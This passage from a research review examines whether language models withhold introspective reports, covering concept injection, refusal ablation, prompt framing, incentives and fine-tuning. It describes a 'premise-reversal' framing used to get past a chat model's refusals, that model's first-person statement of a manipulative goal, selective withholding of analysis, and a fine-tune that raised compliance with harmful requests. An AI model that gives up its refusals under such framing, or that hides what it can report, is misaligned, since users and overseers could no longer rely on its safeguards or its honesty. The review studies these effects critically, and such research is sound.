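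If refusal produced Gemma's default "No", ablation should remove the components responsible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for these components with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "No" and treated the top 200 as candidate gates.

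The highest-ranked gate is in layer 45. It is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as an injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it. The paper calls the features that reduce the gate's activity evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common just after the injection layer. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic, whatever the concept. Each has only a small effect on the gate, which combines their effects.

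Resetting the carriers to their values without an injection roughly doubled the activity of the top gate, both for "trees", which Gemma detects 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detects. Injecting "monuments" therefore weakens the default "No", but not enough to change the answer. This is close to a direct observation of the high-threshold case.

The gate's activity follows the same pattern after refusal ablation as before, and layer 45 remains the most important MLP layer for detection. The refusal direction is also nearly perpendicular to the main direction that separates detected concepts from missed ones. Ablation therefore doesn't switch off the default "No" or make missed concepts resemble detected ones.

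That leaves at least two explanations for the gain. Refusal may push the answer towards "No" in addition to the gate, so that removing it lowers the evidence needed for a yes. This would support the argument for withholding. Alternatively, ablation may let evidence reach the answer by a route that the original model does not use. Some evidence carriers correlate less with detection in the ablated model, and the researchers suggest that alternative channels may have opened. In that case, the ablated model has gained a form of access, and its reports are weaker evidence about what the original was withholding.

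Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation. Their own gates are groups of 32 attention heads in the model itself. When they copied the outputs of such a group from an injected run into a clean run, the models reported a position even though nothing had been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no critical attention head in Gemma, but it tested heads one at a time, while Zou and colleagues selected theirs as a group and for a different task. Both studies found that the components that control whether the model reports something are partly separate from those that determine what it reports.

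Whether the gate counts as suppression depends on its purpose. In ordinary text, the top gate is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "Answer: No", so it seems to belong to a general mechanism for negative answers rather than a rule specific to internal states. It also weakens when the evidence is strong. Both facts make it look more like a safeguard against false alarms than a means of concealment. The refusal direction is a better candidate for suppression, because removing it increases reports while leaving the gate in place.

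### The base model has no hidden ability to restore

The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought roughly as often when there was none as when there was one, so its d′ was close to zero. This contradicts the simplest withholding hypothesis, that a model learns to report its states in pretraining and refusal training then suppresses the ability. Lindsey likewise found no base model whose correct identifications exceeded its false positives. Ablating the refusal direction also doesn't return Gemma to its base state, since the ablated model gives 7.3% false positives and the base model gives 42.3%.

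The published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B show when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still could not tell injected trials from controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took that version and trained it further in several ways, mostly with 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate at strength 4:

| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
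|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Preference optimisation | +14.4 |
| Preference optimisation without safety data | +11.5 |
| Preference optimisation on safety data only | +3.8 |
| Preference optimisation with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference optimisation with the labels reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |

A model that says yes indiscriminately will tend to score lower on injected trials than on controls, because injection makes answers less coherent and the judge counts an incoherent answer as a no. A negative difference therefore does not necessarily mean that the model recognises injections and denies them.

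OLMo's ability to report injections evidently comes from learning to favour better answers over worse ones. Training on the better answers alone is not enough. Safety data are unnecessary, and training on them alone produced the smallest gain of any subject area tested. The training that produces this ability is thus largely distinct from the training that teaches OLMo to refuse.

This is compatible with withholding, but it changes what the model could have withheld. Preference optimisation may create the ability to give an informative answer, while refusal training, often part of the same stage, makes the model use it less often. Ablation would then increase the use of an ability that post-training had created. The base model may also have failed because, without a settled role as an assistant, it did not connect any information it carried about the injection to a question put to "you".

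### Claude models trained not to refuse

Developers can also train a model not to refuse. Lindsey compared the released Claude models with unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same pretrained network but were post-trained to minimise refusals. Some of the older released models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better. This fits the idea that refusals had been masking an ability those models already had.

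The rest of the comparison is less favourable. Some helpful-only versions often claimed to detect thoughts on control trials, while the released models gave essentially no false positives. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 claimed detection significantly more often with an injection than without. But the released versions of Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall after Lindsey subtracted false positives.

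The comparison cannot isolate refusal, because the helpful-only training also places less emphasis on honesty. A model with weaker training in honesty may invent a thought because it was asked for one. Ablation isolates refusal more precisely, since it changes one direction and otherwise leaves the model's weights the same.

### What else the removal might change

Damage to the model probably does not explain the higher detection rate. The judge counts incoherent answers as failures to detect, so a loss of coherence would lower the rate. A more serious alternative is that removing the refusal direction makes the model more agreeable in general. Removing a random direction does not control for this, because it need not have the same effect.

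We can see the problem by converting Gemma's rates into *L*. After ablation, the false positive rate of 7.3% corresponds to an *L* of −2.54 and the hit rate of 63.8% to +0.57, so the injection raises *L* by 3.11. Before ablation, the hit rate of 10.8% corresponds to −2.11. If the injection had raised *L* by the same amount then, *L* without an injection would have been −5.22, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a few hundred control trials could easily have produced no false positives.

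A fixed increase in *L* would thus reproduce all the detection rates, and the rates don't show whether that increase is specific to the question about injected thoughts. Llama 3.1 8B's increase of 3.19 in *Detecting the Disturbance* was about the same size, and it was just as large for unrelated factual questions. Other evidence suggests that Gemma's detection is more specific than Llama's, but the ablated model still needs its own control, with unrelated questions asked during injection, because ablation makes every answer that starts near a firm "No" easier to reverse with a general increase in *L*.

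*Did I See It or Think It?* shows how much the effects of adding the same direction can vary. The researchers found a direction in Gemma3-27B that separated injected trials leaning towards yes from those leaning towards no. They then added it at layer 45 while the model answered questions about concepts they had not used to find it.

With a prompt that asked about the injection before the image, the model had reported no injections. Adding the direction made it report 80% of them, and in 38.7% of trials it named the right concept without mistaking it for part of the image. It gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. It looks as if the model had been withholding these reports. With the standard prompt, however, the same direction mainly produced false alarms. The model reported an injection in 83% of trials without one, claiming thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". With a third prompt,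 adapted from Lindsey's, the direction raised yes answers to 39%, but correct naming stayed at 2.7%, and in 49% of trials the model still described the injected concept as something it saw. Adding the direction can therefore produce correct or false reports, depending on the prompt.

Refusal ablation also changes what models say about things other than themselves. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) ablated refusal in three small chat models and asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much mind various things have.

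| Rated for mind | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| Chatbots in general | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Animals other than humans | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 |

All the increases except the one for humans were statistically significant. The models also expressed slightly more belief in God and in the supernatural, while their scores on a general knowledge test did not change. An earlier paper on the same models, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), found that mind ratings rose whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning first.

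A language model has no inside information about whether the ocean has a mind. If its rating of the ocean rises about as much as its rating of itself, the simplest explanation is that ablation makes it more likely to attribute minds to things in general. The models' ratings of themselves also did not differ significantly from their ratings of chatbots, before or after ablation, so they may have been answering from general beliefs about chatbots. These results support the premise that refusal training discourages claims about inner life, but they are not evidence that those claims are accurate.

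### When no planted state can settle the answer

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) instead suppressed features in a model's activations associated with deception and role-play. The model then claimed subjective experience more often. Šekrst cites this as another sign that something restricts what models say about themselves.

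Suppressing the feature may change much besides the model's honesty, since the feature's label only summarises the texts in which it is active. The model might become more likely to agree, or less likely to give an AI assistant's standard answer. Its claims of experience after the intervention therefore don't establish that it was lying when it denied having experiences. Controls on factual questions could show whether the intervention makes the model more truthful about facts, but they would not show that its claims of experience are true.

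Unlike concept injection experiments, the study by Berg and colleagues had no trials with a known right answer. They could count claims of experience but could not sort them into hits and false positives, so they could not calculate d′ or tell whether the model was reporting a state it had previously withheld or had just become more likely to claim one. Injecting a known state makes that distinction possible, though the result may not support withholding. When Ferrara removed a trained denial of feelings from Qwen, its answers shifted even in trials with a sham injection, and it never named the pain he had injected.

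## Changing the instructions, the framing and the incentives

Refusal ablation changes the network's computation directly, whereas rewording a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. This suggests a simple argument that the model was withholding reports. If rewording alone produces correct reports, the model must already have been able to make them.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't show that the model was withholding a report. A model can also learn an invented code from a few examples in its prompt, and it wasn't withholding knowledge of the code before it saw them. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong, then gets it right when told to write out the steps, had no correct answer to withhold the first time. To show that a model suppressed a report, researchers need evidence that, under the first prompt, information about the injection reached the process that formed the answer.

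Besides lifting a restriction, a new prompt can give the model a method for identifying the state, lower its threshold for saying yes, invite it to play a character with an inner life, or signal which answer the user expects. Control trials, in which the state is absent, can expose the last three effects because they all tend to increase false positives. But a new method may increase only correct reports, as lifting a restriction would, so researchers also have to examine what happened inside the model when it denied the state.

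### A vector that is gone before the question

*Latent Introspection* did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. As a model reads, each attention layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the model can use when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 while it processed the first user message and a fixed, nearly empty reply. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the concept could affect the answer only through the stored keys and values. They began the answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes", averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's vector.

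The simplest prompt explained the experiment much as Lindsey's did and stated that a concept had been injected into the message, but the probability of "yes" was only 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how stored keys and values carry earlier states forward, asserted that language models can introspect, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

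A lower threshold alone cannot explain this. If we treat the average probabilities as rates, d′ rises from about 0.13 to 2.15. If d′ had stayed at 0.13, the hit rate would have been about 1% at a false positive rate of 0.8%. The document must have either helped information about the injection reach the answer or stopped something from blocking that information.

The logit lens results support the blocking explanation. The shift towards "yes" appears around layer 48, peaks around layers 58 to 62 and drops sharply in the last two or three layers. The same pattern appears under the plain prompt, so the injection was affecting the emerging answer even on trials where the model would almost certainly have said no. This pattern is better evidence of withholding than the 39.9%, because it comes from the computation that produced the denial.

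It is less clear that a rule against self-reports causes the signal to weaken in the last layers, because it also weakens there under prompts that lead to correct reports. The researchers suggest that post-training, pretraining or the unfamiliarity of the question might explain the drop, but they did not test these explanations or intervene on the layers involved.

### Information about which concept it was

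In a second test, the researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked which concept, if any, they had injected. A tendency to say "bread" would not help the model, because the answer is a digit whose meaning changes from trial to trial.

They scored the answers by *mutual information*, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Nine equally likely concepts give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty. They left out the "no injection" option and read the answers at layer 62 with the logit lens. The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about six equally likely concepts. Adding the document gave 1.05 bits, which leaves about four, and the best of all their prompts gave 1.66 bits, which leaves about three.

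Some information about the concept was therefore available even when the yes/no answer barely changed, but the amount varied greatly between concepts. With the document, the model picked "programming" on 99.7% of the trials that injected it, but also on 43% of trials on average across the nine concepts. It picked "bread" on 0.2% of bread trials, no more often than on the other trials.

These results do not show that the model recognised an injection. The stored activations may have kept the concept active, which would favour the matching item on the list. With the prompt that gave 1.66 bits, yes/no detection was at chance. Across all prompts, better identification tended to go with better detection (a correlation of 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

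Mutual information also fell in the last layers. The calculation left out the "no injection" option, so a reluctance to claim an injection would not by itself cause this fall. The last layers may therefore weaken information about the concept whatever the question is. If so, the drop in "yes" is not specific to denial.

### Wrong and vague descriptions also help

*Latent Introspection* tested 24 prompts, each combining one of four descriptions of the intervention with one of five documents or no document. One description falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept. Another said only that they had made a concept "more salient", then asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The table gives the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%.

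| Description of the intervention | No document | Document on AI introspection | Best of the other four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injected into activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Weights fine-tuned (false) | about 52% | 84% | 61% |
| Concept made more salient (vague) | 68% | 72–84% | 84% |

The best document for the vague description was "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler. It contains no method and no permission for the model to talk about itself. But the researchers applied the vector throughout the first message, including the document, so a longer message left more stored tokens carrying the concept. Comparing prompts with and without a document therefore varies the planted state as well as the wording.

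The other documents were about as long as the one on AI introspection, so they make a fairer comparison. Measured against them, the gain with the true description is from at most 57% to 70%, rather than from 50%. The content of the introspection document mattered in this model, but the document combined an explanation of the mechanism, an assurance that introspection is possible and reports of other models succeeding. Testing each in a separate document would show which part helped.

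The false description fits poorly with the idea that the prompt taught the model an accurate method, and with the idea that the model had been withholding knowledge of an injection. The question was whether the model detected fine-tuning. There was none, so the true answer was always no, but the 84% figure counts "yes" as correct whenever a concept had been injected. At most, the model could tell that something about its earlier state was different or that a concept was unusually prominent.

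This suggests another reason the plain prompt failed. The model may have had information that would answer "Is some concept prominent?" but no way to connect it to "Did someone inject a thought?" The researchers consider this possibility, and also the possibility that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals triggers a trained denial. Repeating the test after refusal ablation could help distinguish the two explanations. If trained denial causes the gap between the true and vague descriptions, ablation should narrow it.

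The larger models responded differently. With the true description, Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% without a document and 79% to 94% with any of the documents, including one about growing vegetables on a balcony. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% without a document, but the document on AI introspection mainly made it say yes, which reduced its score to 37.9% and raised its false positive rate to 97%. Those figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so Llama claimed an injection more often when there wasn't one than when there was.

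### How specific is the effect?

As a control, the researchers asked unrelated questions after the injection. With the true description, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. This is weak evidence that the injection does not affect unrelated answers, because probabilities near 0% or 100% hardly move. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points, sometimes more than on the question about injection. But with the document on AI introspection, it moved by 39.1 points on the injection question, more than on any control question. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

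*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, argues that if models can detect injected concepts, it is reasonable to infer that they can also access their naturally occurring activations. Its exploratory experiment gives little support to this inference. The researchers had a misaligned, fine-tuned version of the model process the first turn, then passed its stored keys and values to the original model, which therefore received a state that a network had produced by its own processing. On average, "yes" rose by 0.8 points on the question about introspection and by 11.9 points on questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The original model may have had no access to the planted state, or the state may have been too similar to its own to notice.

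### Seven prompts with different pressures

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, using the same injection settings throughout for each model.

| Prompt | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Announces a 50% chance of injection | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
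| Sceptical | Announces a 20% chance and urges caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises mentioning a concept | Moderate detection |
| Structured | Requires a rigid answer format | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, "on the tip of your tongue" | Less detection, more false positives |
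| Unprompted | Asks whether the model notices anything unusual, without mentioning injection | Less detection, more false positives |

The sceptical prompt tests whether a model says yes because it has been led to expect an injection. The prompt understated the injection rate, which was still 50%, and urged caution, both of which should have made yes answers rarer. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, which suggests that their original reports did not depend on encouragement.

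The hints lowered hits and raised false positives, so they made the answers less informative, even though they might have supplied a method by telling the model what an injection would be like. Withholding the explanation had the same effect, although a vague question had helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Evidently, no neutral wording reveals what every model can report. A researcher who tries many prompts should test the best one on new concepts.

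The paper also tested role-play by changing the format of the dialogue. Detection fell but false positives stayed at zero when the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles or removed the role labels. When they asked Gemma to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, or presented the exchange as a story about Alice and Bob, it reported detecting states that did not exist.

### Persuading a model that it cannot feel

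If a belief about what AI systems are makes models deny their states, strengthening that belief should produce more denials. *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) tests this on Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6. In one condition, Kalfus gives each model a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel emotion and asks whether it agrees. Both models agreed, and he keeps each model's reply fixed for the rest of the experiment.

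In another condition, used only with Qwen, Kalfus trains the belief into the model. Qwen first answers questions with the argument in its prompt. Kalfus then fine-tunes a low-rank adapter on 1,200 of these answers with the argument removed, so that the model learns to answer as if it had been persuaded. As a control, he trains another copy the same way with an argument that it cannot count letters, to test whether training a model to accept *any* limitation makes it more likely to deny things.

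Kalfus next asks the model an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works. He injects an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing while the model processes a prewritten answer. He asks about emotion only afterwards, so the vector is not acting directly on the words of the reply. He calls the results preliminary and says they may show internal effects of emotional introspection but do not bear on consciousness.

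The design could show that a belief blocks a report. For example, an unpersuaded Qwen might report the emotion vector more often than the control vector, and a persuaded one might deny both while *L* still distinguished them equally well. If training on letter counting had no such effect, the belief about emotion would be the likely cause. If *L* no longer distinguished the two vectors, the persuasion might have changed the model's access to the state, not just its willingness to report it. Even a positive result would show only that such a belief *can* cause denial, not that it causes ordinary chat models' denials.

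The wording of the final question also matters. A model that accepts that it cannot feel can detect the injected pattern and still deny having felt anything, because it does not count the pattern as a feeling. That denial would be consistent with its stated view, so it would not be concealment. Asking whether activity related to fear had increased during the previous answer would test whether the model can report the state without requiring it to call the state a feeling. The condition with the written argument also needs a control argument of similar length, since its present control has no argument.

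### Answers given in a hypothetical role

When the model's internal state is not known, a change of framing can produce impressive answers that are not evidence of withholding. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) analyses an 86-turn conversation in Korean with one commercial chat model. The model readily analysed other companies' business strategies but declined to judge its own provider, often on the grounds that it had no access to internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and interprets it as the model selectively withholding analysis it could give.

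To get past the refusals, Lee used what he calls a premise-reversal probe. He attributed the model's behaviour to a fictional system, "Model-Z", and asked what purpose that behaviour implied. The model had refused the same question about itself, but it answered this one with a six-part description in the first person, including "My goal is not trust, but reliance." Lee later insisted that Model-Z and the model were the same, and the model accepted this as a rule of the conversation.

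The contrast between companies is reasonable evidence of selective refusal, since the model could clearly do that kind of analysis. But it does not show that the model had information about its own purpose. The probe adds little, because a model can describe a manipulative fictional system without being one, and the conversation already contained many turns about bias and manipulation. The model's acceptance of the final premise shows that it followed the rules of the exchange. Lee disclaims any inference about internal mechanisms or hidden objectives, so the study can at most support a claim that the model withheld analysis, not that it withheld a report of an internal state.

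Lee could easily run a text-only control by giving an unrelated model the transcript up to the last question. If that model wrote a similar description, the content would have come from the conversation. If it did not, the difference might still reflect style or training.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a guessing game to show why a later answer cannot establish an earlier state. Suppose a model agrees to think of a number from 1 to 10 without writing it down, and later says that it was 7. If we replay the same text many times, the model may name different numbers, although its state before the final answer was the same every time. Then no number was fixed in advance in any of the games. The question also adds tokens, which create a new state before the model answers. A self-description that appears only after a change of role may likewise not have existed before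 the question.

### Paying for accuracy instead of affirmation

Promising a model a reward could test whether it withholds reports because of how it weighs the consequences of saying yes. The anti-reward prompt is similar, but it rewards claims of detection, so the best strategy is to say yes on every trial without naming a concept. Neither model did this, which suggests that they were honest or indifferent to the reward, but it does not show whether rewarding accuracy would produce more correct reports.

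Suppose half of the trials contain an injection and a model can achieve 40% hits with 1% false positives. The table shows the average payment per trial under two rules:

| Strategy | 1 point for every yes | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always say no | 0 | 0 |
| Report with 40% hits and 1% false positives | 0.205 | 0.39 |

Only the second rule makes informative reports the best of the three strategies. It still discards information, because a model that considers an injection 30% likely should simply answer no. Asking for a probability *p* solves this. Let *y* be 1 if there was an injection and 0 if there wasn't, and pay

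1 − (*y* − *p*)²

If the model's own estimate is *q*, its expected payment for stating probability *p* is 1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected payment is highest when the model states its estimate. With *q* = 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a flat denial (*p* = 0) earns 0.70. With *q* = 0.9, stating 0.9 earns 0.91 and a denial earns 0.10. A model therefore loses much of its expected payment by withholding strong evidence of a thought, and gains nothing by inventing a thought without evidence.

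Researchers can also keep the yes/no question and vary the stakes. If a hit earns *a* points, a false positive loses *b* points and "no" earns nothing, the model should say "yes" when the probability *q* that "yes" is correct exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is 80% if the penalty for a false positive is four times the reward for a hit, and 20% if the ratio is reversed. If the model was withholding reports because its threshold was high, changing the stakes should leave sensitivity roughly constant. A jump in sensitivity would instead suggest either that the stakes had overridden a rule against reporting or that the new prompt had helped the model use the information.

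The stakes must be the same on trials with and without an injection. The model should receive no feedback until the end, or it could learn the task from its earlier results. Researchers also need to check that the promised points affect the model, for example by testing whether they shift its threshold on uncertain factual questions. If the points have no effect, continued denial of injections is uninformative. Incentives can also change the state itself. Lindsey found that models adjusted their activations when offered an incentive to "think about" a concept. Comparing activations under different stakes would show whether this had happened.

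Points promised in a prompt may have no effect on a model beyond that of the text itself. Researchers could make the reward real by using it to train the model, but training changes the weights and could teach the model to detect injections as well as to report them.

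## Small fine-tunes: unlocking a report or teaching one

Training could still reveal a withheld report if very little of it were enough. A model that already registers an injected vector but habitually denies it might need only a few examples to stop denying it, while a model that has to learn detection from nothing should need many. So if a brief fine-tune makes a model's reports accurate, the argument goes, the model already had self-access and the training only stopped it from withholding the report. An *elicitation fine-tune* is a small amount of training meant to bring out an ability the model already has.

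The main objection is that training can also teach a model to make a report it could not make before. A model's activations may carry information that never affects its reports, and training on labelled examples favours any weight change that makes the reports depend on that information. The model then reports the state correctly even though it had no report to withhold before training, so its success shows only that it can *learn* to report the state.

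### How easily training can find an injected vector

Such a route can be very easy to build for injected vectors, which makes the objection more serious. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them and asked the models which sentence it was. They also trained a linear probe on 288 labelled trials to identify the sentence from the activations at the position where the model would answer. In an early pretraining checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

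An adapter that did no more than this probe would take the model from guessing to near-perfect accuracy after a few hundred examples, which would look just like unlocking a report. Even before pretraining, when the weights were random and the model could not have been withholding anything, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled its labels. However, the injections were four times the length of a typical activation, and weaker ones may leave less information for training to use.

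Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a mathematical reason to expect easy learning. Suppose that activations at the injection point vary between prompts according to a normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance Σ, and that the injection adds *αv*. The best detector computes

*s* = *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)

for the activation *h* and answers yes when *s* exceeds a threshold. In words, it subtracts the usual activation, gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway, and measures how far the remainder points along *v*. Its sensitivity is

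d′ = *α*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

so doubling the strength doubles d′. Apart from the baseline *μ*, which depends on the prompt, the detector is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and a network can easily learn one.

This formula explains why detection is learnable, but a trained model does not follow it exactly. After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B detected 56% of injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Given those two rates and a fixed threshold, the formula implies 29% detection at strength 0.5 and 11% false positives, but the model detected nothing at strength 0.5 and gave no false positives in the main test.

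### Training seven models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a rank-32 adapter. They injected each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. In half of the detection examples, the target answer reported an injection and named the concept. The other half had negative targets and included examples with a vector and a prompt suggesting a different concept, a random vector of matched length, or no vector. The training set contained 6,828 detection examples based on 500 concepts and an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

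They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct naming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

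None of the trained models gave a false positive on trials without a vector. With 125 such trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The models had learned more than a list of words, but they were best at detecting vectors similar to the ones used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors by ten other methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of the new vectors when their cosine similarity to those made by the training method was about 0.8 or more, 64% when it was 0.70, and 0% to 9% when it was below 0.3. If the training had removed a general habit of denying unusual states, it should have helped with a wider range of vectors. This evidence is not decisive, because the less similar vectors may also have had less effect on the model.

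The training also rewarded some false denials. Random vectors change the activations just as concept vectors do, but the target answer for random vectors was negative, and Gemma gave that answer for 94% of them. It had learned to report one family of directions rather than any alteration of its activations.

In Gemma, the change caused by an injected vector gradually rotates from layer to layer, and by the last layer the changes for different concepts point in roughly the same direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa could predict the change at the last layer with a single linear map plus a constant, and adding the predicted change there produced as much detection as the full injection. A similar map worked almost as well for the original model. They conclude that fine-tuning "retargets" an existing computation.

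Before the training, the model already carried the vector through the network in a predictable way. But the direction the vector reached in the original model did not trigger detection in the trained one. The training therefore seems to have supplied the connection to the report rather than unlocked an existing one. That connection is the step that matters for self-access.

The adapter also changed much more than self-reports. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. Removing refusal can raise detection by itself, so part of Qwen's gain may have come from unlocking a report it was already able to make. Researchers could estimate that part by ablating refusal in the original Qwen, or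 by including enough refusals in the training data to keep its behaviour on harmful requests unchanged.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) describe a similar gain as unlocking "latent self-monitoring capacity". They trained the one-billion-parameter Llama to say which of ten sentences carried an injected vector. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Before training, its accuracy was only 15.4% even at the best combination of layer and injection strength, so there was little sign of a latent ability.

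Hahami and colleagues also tested the model on a task it had not been trained on, choosing the more strongly injected of two sentences. The best version raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%, just above the 50% expected from guessing, which is weak evidence that the model has a general ability to read its own activations. Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised accuracy at finding the injected sentence only to 14.9%, so the result again depended on the kind of vector in the training data.

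### Can a single vector teach a skill?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* made a much smaller change to Gemma3-27B. The researchers kept all the weights fixed and trained a *bias vector*, a list of 5,376 numbers added to the output of one MLP layer on every trial. They trained it with one pass through 8,000 examples, made up of ten injected trials and ten control trials for each of 400 concepts. The target answers were a yes that named the concept or a plain no.

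On 100 held-out concepts, the best bias vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7. It produced no false positives. Forced identification, where the researchers write the "yes" for the model, rose by 21.9 points.

There is a good argument that such a vector is too small to teach detection. It is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. The network's existing weights have to make those distinctions. The vector also improved detection of concepts injected after the layer where it acted, and it left the pattern of effective layers largely unchanged. The paper concludes that the vector mainly amplifies existing components and brings out a more assertive style of reporting.

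However, adding a constant can make a neuron carry information it did not carry before. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, *e* − 3), where *e* is 2 with an injection and 0 without one. The output is 0 both times, so the neuron gives later layers no information about the injection. If a constant adds 2 to *e*, the output becomes 1 with an injection and stays 0 without one. A network has many neurons, and training on 8,000 labels can produce a constant that makes some of them useful in this way. If the neuron's cut-off normally sets how much evidence of an injection is enough, the constant has effectively lowered a high threshold. If the neuron normally does something unrelated, training has given it a new task. The small size of the bias vector makes it less likely that training taught the model to report, but does not rule it out.

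The internal evidence supports a change in reporting style, at least in part. The logit lens shows that the bias vector generally pushes towards "YES" a few layers after the point where it acts. The vector also suppresses the strongest of the gates that promote "No", which refusal ablation leaves in place. But with the vector, the layers that contribute most to the answer are closer to the end of the network and include new components, so the vector does not just amplify the original mechanism.

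Suppose the whole gain came from a plain push towards yes, with the vector adding the same amount to *L*, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", on every trial. A gain of 74.7 points would require an increase of at least 3.9, which raises the probability of yes from 12.7% to 87.3%. False positives would stay below 1% if they started below about one in 5,000, which is possible because Gemma gave none with the usual prompt. The actual increase would have to be larger than 3.9, because some concepts start much further from a yes than others.

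However, a simple push toward saying yes cannot explain the improvement in forced identification, because the yes is already written for the model in that test. The target answers may instead have taught the model to name a concept briefly and directly. As with refusal ablation, recording *L* on every trial would help show whether the vector did more than make the model more likely to say yes.

Some other self-reports became worse after the bias vector was added, whereas releasing a general reluctance to describe internal states should have improved them. In one test, the model had to say whether it had written a passage or someone had inserted it into its turn. It detected 36.3% of inserted passages before the bias vector and 16.1% after, while false alarms fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.24 to 0.88, so the model had become worse at telling the passages apart as well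 as less likely to say a passage was inserted. In another test, hints changed the model's answers to general knowledge questions, and its written reasoning mentioned the hint in 37.5% of these cases before the bias vector and 21.5% after. Its answers were about half as long, which probably explains some of this drop.

### Models that predict their own answers

Researchers have also trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour without using concept injection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply would be if they had to continue a list of animals. They checked each answer by giving the model the list in a separate conversation. Untrained models did about as well as always giving the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after training on 30,000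 examples.

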